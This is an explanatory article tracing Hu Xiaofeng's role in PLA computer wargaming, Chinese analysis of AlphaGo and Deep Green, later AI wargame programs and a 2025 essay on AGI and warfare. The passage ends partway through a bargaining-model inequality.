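# Hu Xiaofeng on AlphaGo, wargaming and AI in Chinese military command

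## Hu Xiaofeng and the PLA's computer wargames before AlphaGo

Hu Xiaofeng (胡晓峰) is a military engineer and a professor at the National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing, the highest school of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargames. In 2016 and 2017 he wrote about what AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a human champion at the board game Go, meant for military command. In January 2025 he and his colleague Rong Ming published an article on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence in all areas.

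The NDU answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu belongs to its College of Joint Operations. According to the English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Hu has published more than ten monographs and won several national prizes for science and technology, and by 2020 his audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on the PLA's education platform.

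### Wargames, and an army that last fought in 1979

A wargame (兵棋) is a simulated conflict in which people or programs make decisions for the opposing sides and rules or models determine the results. In *Creating Victorious Condition*, the Taiwanese colonels Tu and Yu distinguish the wargame, which is the simulation tool, from wargaming, which is the series of mock confrontations that people run with it to train, test a plan or anticipate the outcome of an action.

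The modern wargame comes from Prussia. In the 1820s, the Prussian army trained its officers and drew up plans with *Kriegsspiel*, a set of maps, pieces, dice and tables for working out the result of each clash, according to *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術以「電腦兵棋」為例*, Hsieh's (2023) study of American and Chinese computer wargames. Computer wargames keep that structure but replace the dice and tables with software, which can track far more units than an umpire with a rulebook.

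The PLA has a particular reason to want such games, because China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. Its forces have since patrolled against pirates and served as peacekeepers abroad, but neither job teaches much about fighting a powerful state. In *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, described intense concern in China about "peace disease", the decay of an army that never fights. In *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory* (2021), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin found that Chinese military leaders regard wargaming as a way to "learn warfare from the laboratory". The PLA seems to prefer computer wargames to other kinds because they are cheap and give practice in making command decisions, which the PLA counts among its long-standing weaknesses.

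Games also feed into exercises with real troops, and the results of those exercises feed back into game design. Both need someone to play the enemy, which the PLA calls the blue force (蓝军). The PLA itself is red, whereas American forces use red for the enemy, as Jamestown Foundation's *China's 2007 Military Training Guidelines and the PLA's Evolving Approach* points out. Unlike a scripted enemy, a blue force that reacts makes training harder and pushes officers to take the initiative when the situation changes.

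Hu used two more Chinese terms in everything he wrote. Informatized warfare (信息化) is the PLA's name for war in which networks and information technology link forces and weapons. Intelligentized warfare (智能化) is the stage it expects next, in which AI is as central as information technology is now. *The Coming Wave* (2025), a War on the Rocks article on a Chinese commercial wargame, describes informatization as spreading technology through fighting units until they form a system of systems, and intelligentization as using AI to help with decisions at every level. Intelligentized warfare was still in the future when Hu built his first games. Kania (2019), in *Learning without Fighting*, a slide presentation with the same title as the China Brief article, quoted a Chinese defense white paper's description of it as "on the horizon".

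### From systems engineering to the NDU

In *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Dean Cheng, a specialist on the Chinese military then at the Heritage Foundation, pieced together Hu's career from Chinese news reports. He qualifies much of it with "apparently" or "reportedly", and the same uncertainty applies to the account below.

Military education in China nearly collapsed under Mao Zedong, who feared that a professional officer corps would become a rival to the Communist Party. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 shut many of the schools. Hu was among the first students to enter military education after China revived its national examinations. He enrolled at the newly reestablished National University of Defense Technology, in the Systems Engineering and Mathematics Department of Qian Xuesen, the scientist widely credited with founding China's missile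 and space programs. Systems engineering is the design and management of large projects whose parts affect one another, such as a rocket program. Kania also traces the PLA's first military simulations to Qian, along with its use of operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use limited resources. After graduating, Hu seems to have worked on military information systems.

In 1997 Hu moved to the NDU to take charge of the PLA's computer wargaming, reportedly on the order of the Central Military Commission. Senior officers wanted someone who knew systems engineering. The 1991 Gulf War had persuaded them that the next war would differ from the Second World War in more than its weapons, and that classroom discussion could not prepare officers for it.

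The PLA already had wargaming software by then, or was about to get it, with names such as "Joint 99" and the "Red Star System". According to a Chinese assessment quoted by War on the Rocks, leaders did not trust the software, staff offices did not know it, and units "don't wish to use it". Part of the problem was how the PLA developed it. Nobody had settled whether programmers or officers should lead the work, the two groups coordinated badly, and the results were clumsy. The PLA also had too many separate games. The army's staff college at Shijiazhuang, the headquarters of the military regions and possibly those of the services each had a wargaming center, and their games had too little in common to be a good basis for training the services to fight together.

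In 1999 the PLA merged its wargaming efforts and warfighting laboratories into one organization centered on the NDU, and made Hu chief designer of the whole project. At first he had trouble finding enough people who could write the programs. The team visited several military regions, interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. The interviews may matter more than the amount of code, since the earlier software had suffered because programmers and officers worked separately.

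### Whetstone, Absolute Victory and the system of 2007

Chinese military writing, like Western military writing, divides war into three levels. Tactics concerns single fights, a campaign is a connected series of operations by large forces in one theater, and strategy covers the war as a whole, including its political aims and the economy behind it. Hu's work on wargame systems moved from the lower levels to the higher ones, and he then tried to link them.

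The "Whetstone" series, also translated as "Sword Sharpening", apparently came into use in the early 2000s. It simulated a campaign to train commanders and staff at that level. Cheng describes it as China's first computer exercise on the scale of a war zone, with participants connected through an internal network.

"Absolute Victory" was the first Chinese computer wargame at the strategic level. Hu added economic and political elements to the military ones. He also seems to have designed an "immersion style" networked game in which many players practice making strategic decisions at the same time. Politics was a natural subject for the PLA to simulate because it is the armed wing of a party. ISW notes that PLA wargamers have also experimented with political warfare.

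In 2007 Hu apparently began work on a system to link the strategic and campaign levels, which affect each other. National leaders decide how far to escalate, which determines what a theater commander may attack, and a lost battle changes what the leaders are willing to risk. A game that covers only one level has to treat the other as fixed.

Hsieh, who works at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, gives two external reasons for the project. Just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces in Qatar ran a large computer wargame, Internal Look, and the invasion broadly followed the course of the game. In the same year, Taiwan adopted an American system, the Joint Theater Level Simulation, for its annual Han Kuang exercise. In 2007, the NDU's office for campaign wargaming received orders to develop a large system. A prototype was reportedly ready in late 2010 and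 was first tested in a Jinan Military Region exercise in June 2011. The PLA announced the system's success in 2014. Hsieh relies on the PLA's own newspaper for this account of the system's development.

Hsieh dates China's first real step in building wargame systems to 2007 and calls the 2014 system the first of its kind. Kania also says Hu's effort began in 2007, but Cheng says he delivered Whetstone several years before 2007. The most likely explanation is a difference in terminology. Whetstone was a series of "command training models", and the PLA may have kept the word *bingqi* for the later and larger system. Either way, Hu had been working on the problem for a decade when the 2007 project began.

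Chinese writers of the time thought officers had grounds to trust the new systems more than the old. Earlier games had followed a script or let someone's opinion decide who won, while the newer ones let players choose their moves and calculated the results. When one game showed heavy casualties, the players could call up the algorithms behind the figure. An army chief of staff told the Chinese press that playing with incomplete information had thoroughly changed how commanders and staffs thought. By 2013, according to press reports cited in War on the Rocks, military regions were using tactical wargames and the individual services were running games of their own. Officers speaking to official newspapers have every reason to be enthusiastic, so their praise is weaker evidence than the spread of the games, which shows that units had come to use them. It is harder to establish whether the games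 made better commanders, because an army at peace has few ways to find out.

### War as a complex system

Hu and a colleague, Luo Pi, explained why such games were worth the trouble in *Wargaming* (Hu and Luo, 2016), a paper for a Chinese journal of command and control. According to the abstract, the nature of a complex system determines how people must manage it, and wargaming can give decision-makers support suited to that task. Hu and Luo then apply this idea to developing the software, organizing exercises and managing the engineering.

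A complex system is one whose many interacting parts produce behavior that nobody can predict from the parts taken singly. To see what follows for war, it helps to start with the opposite approach. The classic equations of combat are those of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Suppose two forces of size A and B shoot at each other, and each loses men in proportion to the number of enemies firing:

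dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The constants a and b measure how deadly each side's fire is. The two equations imply that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight, so an analyst can calculate the winner and the number of survivors before it starts. If 1,000 soldiers meet 800 of equal quality and both sides fight to the end, the larger force wins with 600 left, since 1,000² − 800² = 600².

These equations leave out the decisions each force makes, such as whether to retreat, hide or call for help, and its guesses about what the other will do next. In a campaign, those choices largely determine the outcome, and each depends on the others. For example, a commander might move the reserve north because a landing in the south looks like a feint. The enemy sees the reserve move and turns the feint into the main attack. Nobody could have predicted that result, even with perfect data on every ship and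 battalion, because it depended on how each side reacted to the other.

On this view, a commander has no solution to calculate, but he can learn by playing the war out repeatedly. Each game shows one way the war might go, and the next goes differently because his opponent has also learned something. After many rounds, he begins to see which outcomes recur and which early choices rule out later ones. Chinese writers on wargaming asked for much the same thing when they said that a game should identify a campaign's key points and most important decisions.

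Such a game still uses equations, but only to settle each engagement. Hsieh explains that many commercial wargames use Lanchester's laws or a fixed probability of a kill for this. The players look at the result, change their plans and fight the next engagement, until the whole contest is decided. Other systems have no human players. They run the same battle many times with random numbers, a technique known as the Monte Carlo method, and compare plans by the average result and the spread around it. This helps analysts choose between plans or weapons, but commanders don't take part and so don't learn from it. The PLA had come to simulation through this kind of mathematical operations research. In Hsieh's judgment, it suited the study of single weapons and small engagements, but was of little use for training or for working out how the services should fight together. Hsieh infers, from thin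 public evidence, that the NDU's system was a game for human players.

Other researchers shared Hu's view of war as a complex system, and by 2009 there was already enough work for Yuan and Mao to review in *An Analysis of Present Study of War Complexity System*. They covered simulation, complexity theory and "meta-synthesis", Qian Xuesen's method of combining expert judgment with data and computer models, and found defects in the existing methods. Hu stood out because he had a working wargame system and officers to play it.

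If nobody can predict a war from its parts, nobody can build a faithful model of one from its parts either, and an officer who plays a wrong model many times will thoroughly learn the wrong lessons. The success of Internal Look does not answer this objection, because a war as lopsided as the invasion of Iraq is among the easiest to forecast. Hu and Luo's claim partly survives the objection because they offer wargaming as "auxiliary" support for decisions, which leaves the decision with the commander and does not require the game to predict anything. But the game still has to be right about which actions tend to lead to which results, and the political and economic parts of a strategic game are much harder to check than the range of a missile.

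The abstract of *Intelligent Wargaming System* (Hu and Qi, 2021) lists the main problems of existing wargame systems among the paper's subjects and names the modeling of cognition as the defining feature of the next generation. Chen, reporting on the work for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted Hu and his colleagues as saying that a new system should be treated as a "living organism" that keeps changing as the world does, whereas the older approach delivered a finished product for use in a closed setting. Cognition is the difficult part because the equations leave out how a commander reads the situation and what he expects the enemy to do. Officers supply this themselves when they play both sides, but a computer playing blue has to get it from another source.

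## What Hu took from AlphaGo, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 Hu and his colleagues studied two programs that might show how to build a computer opponent for wargames, one that could judge a battle and decide what to do next. Deep Green was an American attempt to give commanders a simulator that ran alongside the battle, and AlphaGo was the program that beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion, that March. Hu's articles from this period are hard to obtain, so this account relies on abstracts and a later summary by other researchers.

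### Deep Green

A military staff normally writes one main plan and a few alternatives. If the battle departs from all of them, the staff has to plan again during the fighting. Deep Green, a program the US defense research agency DARPA ran in the 2000s, was meant to keep producing alternatives during the battle. *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article from the American military communications association AFCEA, describes a system that would track the possible outcomes of a mission and prompt officers to decide at key times, so that they stayed ahead of the enemy's decisions.

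The design had three main parts. A commander would sketch a plan on a digital map with a drawing tool called Commander's Associate, which would turn the sketch into instructions for a simulator. The simulator, Blitzkrieg, would play both sides' plans against each other many times and produce a branching set of possible futures. Crystal Ball would then compare reports from the real battle with those futures, discard the ones that no longer fitted, estimate how likely the rest were and warn of upcoming decisions.

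Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river by the eastern of two bridges. In some of the simulated futures the enemy defends that bridge, in others he blows it up, and in others he withdraws. If scouts then see enemy engineers driving toward the bridge, the program raises its estimate of the odds that the enemy will blow it up. It alerts the commander that he has perhaps an hour to decide whether to use the western bridge instead, and his staff starts work on that option before they need it.

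The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which had a $5.9 million share of the work on Deep Green, wrote in *Beyond Chess* that the system might help commanders anticipate enemy moves and might obtain more computing power for itself when a situation became too dire. Chinese researchers were following the program well before AlphaGo. In *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*, Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013) wrote that its innovation was to embed simulation in the command system, where it could support an operation already under way. The PLA, by contrast, mostly used wargames to prepare commanders beforehand.

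Hu and Rong Ming wrote about Deep Green in the *Journal of Command and Control* in 2016. The same journal published another author's article on Deep Green and AlphaGo that year, so Hu was not the only one to connect the two. The abstract of a longer article with Hu as third author, *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2016), gives a clearer picture of what Hu's department thought of Deep Green. Guo, He and colleagues used the program as their main example of how far intelligent command systems had come and where they fell short. They argued that military information systems had achieved a lot in recent decades, but that the technology for understanding, reasoning and deciding had become the bottleneck.

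In the bridge example, such a bottleneck would appear because the simulator can only produce futures from the enemy plans that someone has given it, and the software also has to decide what the engineers are doing there. They may be about to destroy the bridge or repair it for an attack, or they may be driving past in full view because the enemy wants the brigade to go west. Sensors can detect the trucks, but faster simulation doesn't give the software the ability to judge what they mean, which Chinese writers call situation understanding (态势理解).

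Guo and colleagues thought deep learning might. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculations, by adjusting their internal numbers until they give the right answers on a large set of examples. The journal received the article on June 30, 2016, three and a half months after deep learning produced its most famous result up to then.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

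AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016. Tian (2016) recalled in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that many people had expected professional players to stay ahead of computers for another 10 to 30 years.

Programs that play board games usually search a tree of moves and replies. A chess player has about 35 moves per turn and a Go player about 250, according to Science and Technology Daily (2016), the newspaper of China's science ministry. Looking four moves ahead therefore requires examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programs also save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move. The Taiwanese mathematics magazine 數理人文 explained that this works well for games like chess, but that Go has too many branches at each level for a brute-force search to get deep.

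DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, published its method in *Nature* in January 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the breadth and depth of its search tree. A policy network narrowed the choice of moves, and a value network evaluated positions so that the program did not have to play every line to the end.

DeepMind first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. For each board position, the network gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind adjusted it until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The improved copy beat the original in 80% of their games.

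DeepMind also used self-play to train the value network. It took about 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and labeled each with the game's winner. The value network learned from these examples to estimate a player's chance of winning from any position.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. For each move *a* in a position *s*, it stored three numbers: the policy network's probability P, the number of times N that the search had already tried the move, and the average result Q of those tries. At each step down the tree it took the move with the highest value of

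Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total tries) / (1 + N(s,a))

where *c* is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from a position. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 50 = 0.08. A move with a probability of only 0.04, tried once, gets 0.04 × 10 / 2 = 0.2. The unlikely move therefore gets another look unless its average result is worse by more than 0.12. In this way the program mostly followed the policy network's suggestions but did not ignore the rest.

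When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. It then updated the average score of each move leading to that position and started again from the current board. After many thousands of these runs, it played the move it had tried most often.

Lee won only the fourth game, because AlphaGo misjudged a position. Tai (2016), who covered the match from Seoul, reported that Lee thought for 20 minutes before playing move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo answered quickly and estimated that its reply had a winning chance of over 70%. The DeepMind team didn't see the position turn sharply against it until around move 87. AlphaGo then gave away so much with moves 93 and 97 that professionals watching said the computer had crashed. It had misread the situation for several moves,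 even though both players in Go see every stone and it had trained on tens of millions of positions.

### The PLA's workshop on the match

Kania (2017) reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the match led to high-level seminars and symposiums in the PLA. One was a workshop on the match and what AI could do for military command and decision-making. In April 2016, within weeks of the last game, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of the views expressed there. The participants came from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, the NDU and the National University of Defense Technology. They seem to have worried that the PLA would fall a generation behind the American military, as it had when information technology changed warfare.

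There is no confirmation that Hu attended the workshop, though he was an obvious person to invite because he taught at one of those institutions and had built its wargames. Its views therefore can't be assumed to be his. His own work on the subject was under way by July 2016, when a Chinese website posted a lecture of his on the difficulty of making command information systems intelligent. The lecture included a long analysis of Deep Green.

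Some Chinese military writers took the resemblance between Go and war almost literally. In June 2017, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. In an article later that year, Hu put much more weight on the elements of a wargame that Go lacks.

### Five difficulties and two tasks

Hu, He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang published "AlphaGo's breakthrough and the challenges of wargaming" in *Science & Technology Review* in 2017. Their argument is known through a 2023 review, *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, by Yin, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The review cited the paper as a comprehensive survey of wargaming, although its own subject was programs that play wargames against people.

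According to Yin and colleagues, Hu and his co-authors began with what a wargame needs: players, a simulated battlefield and forces, and a directing staff that runs the exercise. They argued that the hard part is simulating intelligent human behavior, so wargaming would have to get past a bottleneck in situation understanding. They proposed possible ways to do this and to have machines make decisions on their own. Guo and colleagues had found the same bottleneck in command systems the year before. This makes sense, because a simulated enemy commander and an adviser to a real one both have to work out what is happening and what to do about it.

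Hu and his co-authors named five difficulties, each phrased as a change from one state to another. Yin and colleagues list them without explanation, so the explanations below are interpretations of the Chinese phrases and do not come from Hu.

| Difficulty | Likely meaning in a wargame |
|---|---|
| Turning the fake into the real (假变真) | The simulated war has to resemble a real one closely enough for its lessons to hold |
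| Turning the coarse into the fine (粗变细) | A counter that stands for a whole division has to become many units with their own positions, supplies and orders |
| Turning the rigid into the living (死变活) | Forces that follow a script have to react to what the other side does |
| Turning the static into the moving (静变动) | A picture of the battlefield at one moment has to become an account of how it is changing |
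| Turning nothing into something (无变有) | The game has to produce things that no record contains, such as a new tactic or a war that nobody has fought |

"Nothing into something" is the least certain in meaning, but it might refer to creating opponents, data or plans where none exist. "Rigid" and "static" also overlap, since a force that reacts will change the situation. The difference may be that a living opponent changes a battle on purpose, while a storm or a fuel shortage changes it without anyone deciding to.

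Hu and his co-authors reduced the five to two tasks: judging and understanding the battlefield situation, and deciding correctly what to do next. They also held that what a commander must understand about the situation depends on the level of command. A company commander may need to know whether a wood hides a tank, while a theater commander needs to know whether an offensive is a diversion. If they are right, learning to find hidden tanks would do little to help a network recognize a diversion.

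The two tasks look a lot like those of AlphaGo's two networks, a value network that judged positions and a policy network that proposed moves. Yin and colleagues report that Hu saw new opportunities for wargaming in AlphaGo and similar techniques, but they do not report that he drew this parallel. In their experiment, Guo and colleagues used data from the NDU's wargame exercises to train networks to judge how much of a threat an opposing force posed as a whole and which side the situation favored. The second judgment is close to what the value network did in Go. Guo and colleagues described the results as preliminary and presented them as a sign of deep learning's potential value to command systems.

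A network trained on recorded wargames learns who tends to win in the NDU's game, so if the game overrates a missile, the network will too.

AlphaGo's training also depended on several features of Go that wargames lack. Yin and colleagues compared the two and found that wargames add hidden information, cooperation between units, unequal sides and a large element of chance. Each of these affects a particular part of AlphaGo's method:

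- **Human examples.** The policy network started from millions of expert moves. High-level human play is scarce in wargames, and a program that learns without it needs far more computing.
- **Self-play.** Two copies of a Go program improve together because they have the same stones. In a typical wargame scenario for seizing ground, red has the weaker force but better scouts, and blue has more tanks. Training both sides in the same way can leave the weaker one without much improvement.
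- **Judging positions.** In the wargames that Yin and colleagues describe, dice modify the result of every attack. The same attack might wipe out a squad or do nothing, and a lost unit never comes back. A good decision can therefore lose the game, which makes it hard to learn from results which positions were good.

In a review submitted in 2021, Yin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and chance in wargames. They thought existing techniques gave researchers a foundation for the problems wargames share with other games. Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, described how researchers had moved from Go to real-time strategy games, the popular games closest to wargaming.

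### What the numbers capture and what they leave out

Comparisons between Go and war often start with the number of possibilities. A made-up example, not taken from Hu, shows how much of his list such numbers cover.

A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, one for each point on the board, and can see every stone. In a small wargame where a commander has 20 units and can give each of them one of ten orders, there are 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a single turn. That is more than the number of eight-move sequences in Go, assuming 250 possible moves a turn. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

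The commander also can't see the enemy. If five identical enemy units are hiding on a map of 100 hexes, with no more than one in each hex, they can stand in

100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

different ways. Suppose a drone searches 30 of the hexes and finds them all empty. The number falls to 12,103,014, so one flight has ruled out 84% of the arrangements.

These counts capture the step from coarse to fine quite well. If the commander splits each of his 20 units in two, the number of combined orders goes from 10^20 to 10^40. The counts also capture part of the step from static to moving, because the choices multiply every turn. Over ten turns, one side with 20 units has 10^200 possible sequences of orders.

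But size is the obstacle AlphaGo did most to overcome. Yin and colleagues put the number of possible states at about 10^360 in Go and 10^160 in two-player poker without a betting limit, yet programs beat top players at Go first. A policy network could handle the 10^20 combinations in much the same way, by choosing an order for one unit, then choosing the next unit's order based on the orders already chosen. It would make 20 choices among ten options each, though it might miss plans that only work when several units do something unusual together. Poker is difficult for a different reason. On average, about a thousand possible situations look identical to a player, and the best move depends on which one is real.

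The 12,103,014 arrangements of hidden units that remain after the drone flight are not equally likely, since an enemy who plans to attack will place his units differently from one who plans to retreat. The commander has to estimate his opponent's intentions to know which arrangements to consider. He also has to allow for an opponent who saw the drone and will move because of it. Counting every possible reply does not show which one a thinking enemy would choose, and that choice distinguishes a living opponent from a rigid one.

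The game has 10^20 combinations of orders whether or not its rules give tanks a realistic chance of crossing a marsh. Self-play can't correct the rules either. In Go the rules are the whole game, so a program that wins under them is good at Go, but a program that plays millions of rounds of a faulty wargame may become very good at exploiting the fault. It can still be useful to a staff if officers know the marsh better than the people who wrote the rules, because they can then examine a surprising plan and reject it if it depends on tanks crossing too easily.

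The figure of 10^20 doesn't cover turning nothing into something, because it assumes that each unit has ten possible orders and that someone has already listed them. A commander might think of opening a dam to flood the valley, but if the program's designers never thought of it, the program will not find that plan however long it searches.

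## Machine wargame players and Hu's article on general AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Hu and his colleagues named situation understanding as the bottleneck in wargaming. That September, a Chinese program won a wargame contest against people. Other machine players followed, but their games left out much of what Hu had called hard. By 2025, Hu was writing about machines that might surpass humans altogether.

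### Contests against people

The 2017 contest took place at the NDU's Joint Operations College, during a forum on AI and wargaming. Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, played without human help and beat human teams seven to one, according to Kania. That December it beat top teams three to one. In April 2018 the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, ran a contest called "Decisive Victory". An "AI commander program" named Xiao Yi won six to two against players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University.

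These are very few games. If each point in a score stands for one game, it is easy to work out how often a program no better than its opponents would do at least as well by luck:

| Contest | Opponents | Score | Chance for an equal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet 1.0, September 2017 | Human teams | 7:1 | 3.5% |
| Prophet 1.0, December 2017 | Top human teams | 3:1 | 31% |
| Xiao Yi, April 2018 | Players from two civilian institutions | 6:2 | 14% |

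Prophet won ten of its twelve games across the two results, and an equal player would do at least that well about 2% of the time. Prophet was therefore probably better than its opponents at the game they played, but Xiao Yi's result is weak evidence. How strong the opponents were is also unclear. 張 (2026), in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, describes Prophet's 2017 opponents as a team of senior staff officers, but Kania mentions only human teams. 張, a Taiwanese reserve colonel, relies largely on press reports.

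Prophet seems to have played land battles, since the organizers planned to move on from simple land scenarios to sea, air and cyber warfare. Xiao Yi's platform was meant for research on decisions in aerospace. As far as Kania reports, neither contest involved a theater commander's problem of judging what a whole campaign is about. The rules also fixed which orders a unit could receive, so the programs never had to invent a new kind of action, and nobody had to show that the game resembled a real war.

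Most Chinese wargame programs of that period followed rules written by programmers, rather than learning to play as AlphaGo had. Yin and colleagues explain that the programmers studied strong human players and wrote down their methods, often in a branching structure called a behavior tree. Such a program might check whether an enemy tank is in range, fire if it is, and otherwise move to the nearest free hill. Some reached the level of professional players in particular scenarios. But the programmers had done much of the work of understanding the situation beforehand, and the programs were inflexible and bad at estimating an enemy's intentions when conditions were uncertain. If Prophet worked this way, its wins are weak evidence that a machine can understand a battle for itself.

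### What the 2023 review left unsolved

By 2021, when Yin and colleagues finished their review, researchers had begun to train wargame programs by reinforcement learning. They first made the task much easier. One group trained its program on a fight between two tanks on each side, and another gave each side the same mix of tanks and infantry vehicles. Equal forces remove one of the main differences between a wargame and Go. The Institute of Automation's AlphaWar learned from human games and then from self-play. In 2020 it passed what the reviewers call a Turing test against professional-level players. A Turing test measures whether people can tell a machine from a person, so the result shows that AlphaWar played like a human, but not that it played better than one.

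The review lists several obstacles besides unequal sides and chance. Strategies can beat each other in a circle. A fast tank attack might overrun scattered scouts, an ambush might destroy the tanks, and the scouts might find the ambush in time to shell it. A program that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through these strategies without improving. A tank and an infantry squad also take different amounts of time to finish an order, while most methods for teaching units to cooperate assume that the units act in step. Researchers had also done little on surprises such as a collapsed bridge, bad weather, falling morale or unexpected reinforcements, which are ordinary in war and bear directly on what Hu called turning the static into the moving.

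Yin and colleagues suggested that a large pretrained model might adapt to many scenarios, though they saw no obvious goal to train it on. Yin and several others then tried a different version of the idea in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), using a language model to command a large land force without retraining it. The model first gives each team a broad task, then breaks that task into orders for single units. Teams exchange messages, and the program keeps a memory of earlier play and records what went wrong after a defeat. In one lost game, the red vehicles drove ahead of the infantry into an ambush. After several rounds of reflection, they followed the infantry instead.

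The program won 81% of its games against three other programs, including AlphaWar. Its win rate fell to 74.4% without messages between teams and to 78% without memory. This is real progress on cooperation and on adapting to new maps, on which the program still won between 76% and 80% of its games.

Unequal sides remain a problem, although the size of the gap depends on the scenario. The program won 90.7% of its games as blue and 71.3% as red on the main map, but the gap was between one and six percentage points on three maps in a separate test. Chance is harder to judge, because a win rate averages out luck over many games, whereas a commander fights a campaign once. All the opponents were programs, so the 81% can't be compared with Prophet's scores against people. The first work Wang and colleagues cite is a 2020 article by Hu and Qi Dawei, and its title is a question about how far game-playing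 is from operational command.

### A commander in the laboratory

The NDU itself took another approach and tried to imitate a human commander. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (2024) that researchers at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had built a "virtual commander" with the experience, thought patterns, personality and even the flaws of a human one. It held supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA, but the researchers confined it to the laboratory. China forbids AI from leading its armed forces, and only the Central Military Commission may mobilize them.

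Chen named Jia Chenxing as the team's leader and dated the team's paper to May 2024. A library catalogue dates what is probably the same work, Jia, Ming and Ge's *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, to February 2025. According to its abstract, the purpose was to test plans for joint campaigns in simulations with no human in the loop. Existing simulations had units that could fight but no commander able to make intelligent decisions. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* also mentions a shortage of human commanders to take part in simulations.

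Jia and colleagues based their model on a theory of how experienced people decide under pressure. According to the theory, a commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type and thinks of an action that has worked before, without comparing every option. He imagines how the action would go and uses it unless he sees a problem. The approach addresses Hu's problem of simulating human behavior more directly than Prophet did, and a machine with human flaws could be a more realistic enemy for officers to train against. But recognition depends on experience, so such a commander would be weakest in a kind of war that nobody has fought. The abstract describes a framework and a set of models but gives no results against human commanders.

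### Wargames spread through the PLA

By late 2025 the PLA was putting much of its effort into combining people and machines. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, reported that December on a meeting in Xuchang where 20 units and academies demonstrated their games. That year was the first with large-scale wargame trials across the force. Developers followed the principle of "one battle, one game", keeping common technical standards but writing detailed rules for each operation. This is a practical answer to Hu's demand for finer detail, but the resulting games may not carry over to a different battle.

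Officers at the Naval Aviation University had made a tabletop game that players liked but that took too long to score, so they had a computer do the calculations and left the strategy to people. Wu Keyu of the National University of Defense Technology told the broadcaster that AI had become necessary in wargames but that planners must keep humans in the loop. The national wargame contest that month included an event in which people and machines played together. Beijing University of Chemical Technology's *Students from the College of Information Science and Technology won the National* (2025) reports that a student team won it. A week before the contest, the China Institute of Command and Control's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025) had set a standard for building such systems.

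The National University of Defense Technology developed a more autonomous program, Battle Skull. 張 reports that in a simulated naval battle at the 2020 national contest, it acted without human orders to coordinate ships' air defenses with the surviving aircraft and use decoys to make the enemy waste ammunition. 張 also says Prophet uses past data and models of behavior to estimate where hidden units are when sensors fail. That would be a step toward situation understanding, but 張 gives no error rate for the estimates.

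張 is more cautious about the data behind these programs. The PLA has no recent experience of naval war, so its models may fit simulated battles too closely and fail in a real one. The American military collects far more data from its sensors and operations, but it hasn't fought a navy the size of China's since 1945. Both countries therefore face Hu's problem of turning the fake into the real, which more games will not solve.

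### Rong and Hu on general AI

Rong Ming and Hu published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in the PLA's newspaper on January 21, 2025. The English translator drafted the translation with AI and then edited it against the Chinese. The essay is for military readers and contains no experiments of its own, and many of its points are phrased as questions.

Rong and Hu open the article by rejecting the view that AI only improves existing weapons and that enthusiasm for it will fade as enthusiasm for cyberweapons did. They argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any human, and that it would speed up science and technology as a whole. They also argue that AI's current uses, such as intelligence analysis, training and logistics, are too varied to count as mere improvements. This argument is weaker, since an army that analyzes intelligence faster is still doing something it did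 before. Faster science is a better reason because it could produce weapons nobody has yet designed.

### Would AGI end war?

Rong and Hu start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's idea that wars begin when the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI made those judgments more accurate, there might be fewer wars. They accept that AGI would prevent many mistakes, but argue that its opacity and people's lack of experience with it would create new uncertainty, an "artificial intelligence fog". Good predictions could also make leaders overconfident. And if AGI favored attack, striking first would be the best defense.

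A simple model, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, helps to separate these claims. Two countries dispute something worth 1. Country A thinks it would win a war with probability p, B thinks it would win with probability q, and war would cost them c and d. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least p − c, and B any that gives it at least q − d. A settlement acceptable to both exists only if

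p + q ≤ 1 + c + d

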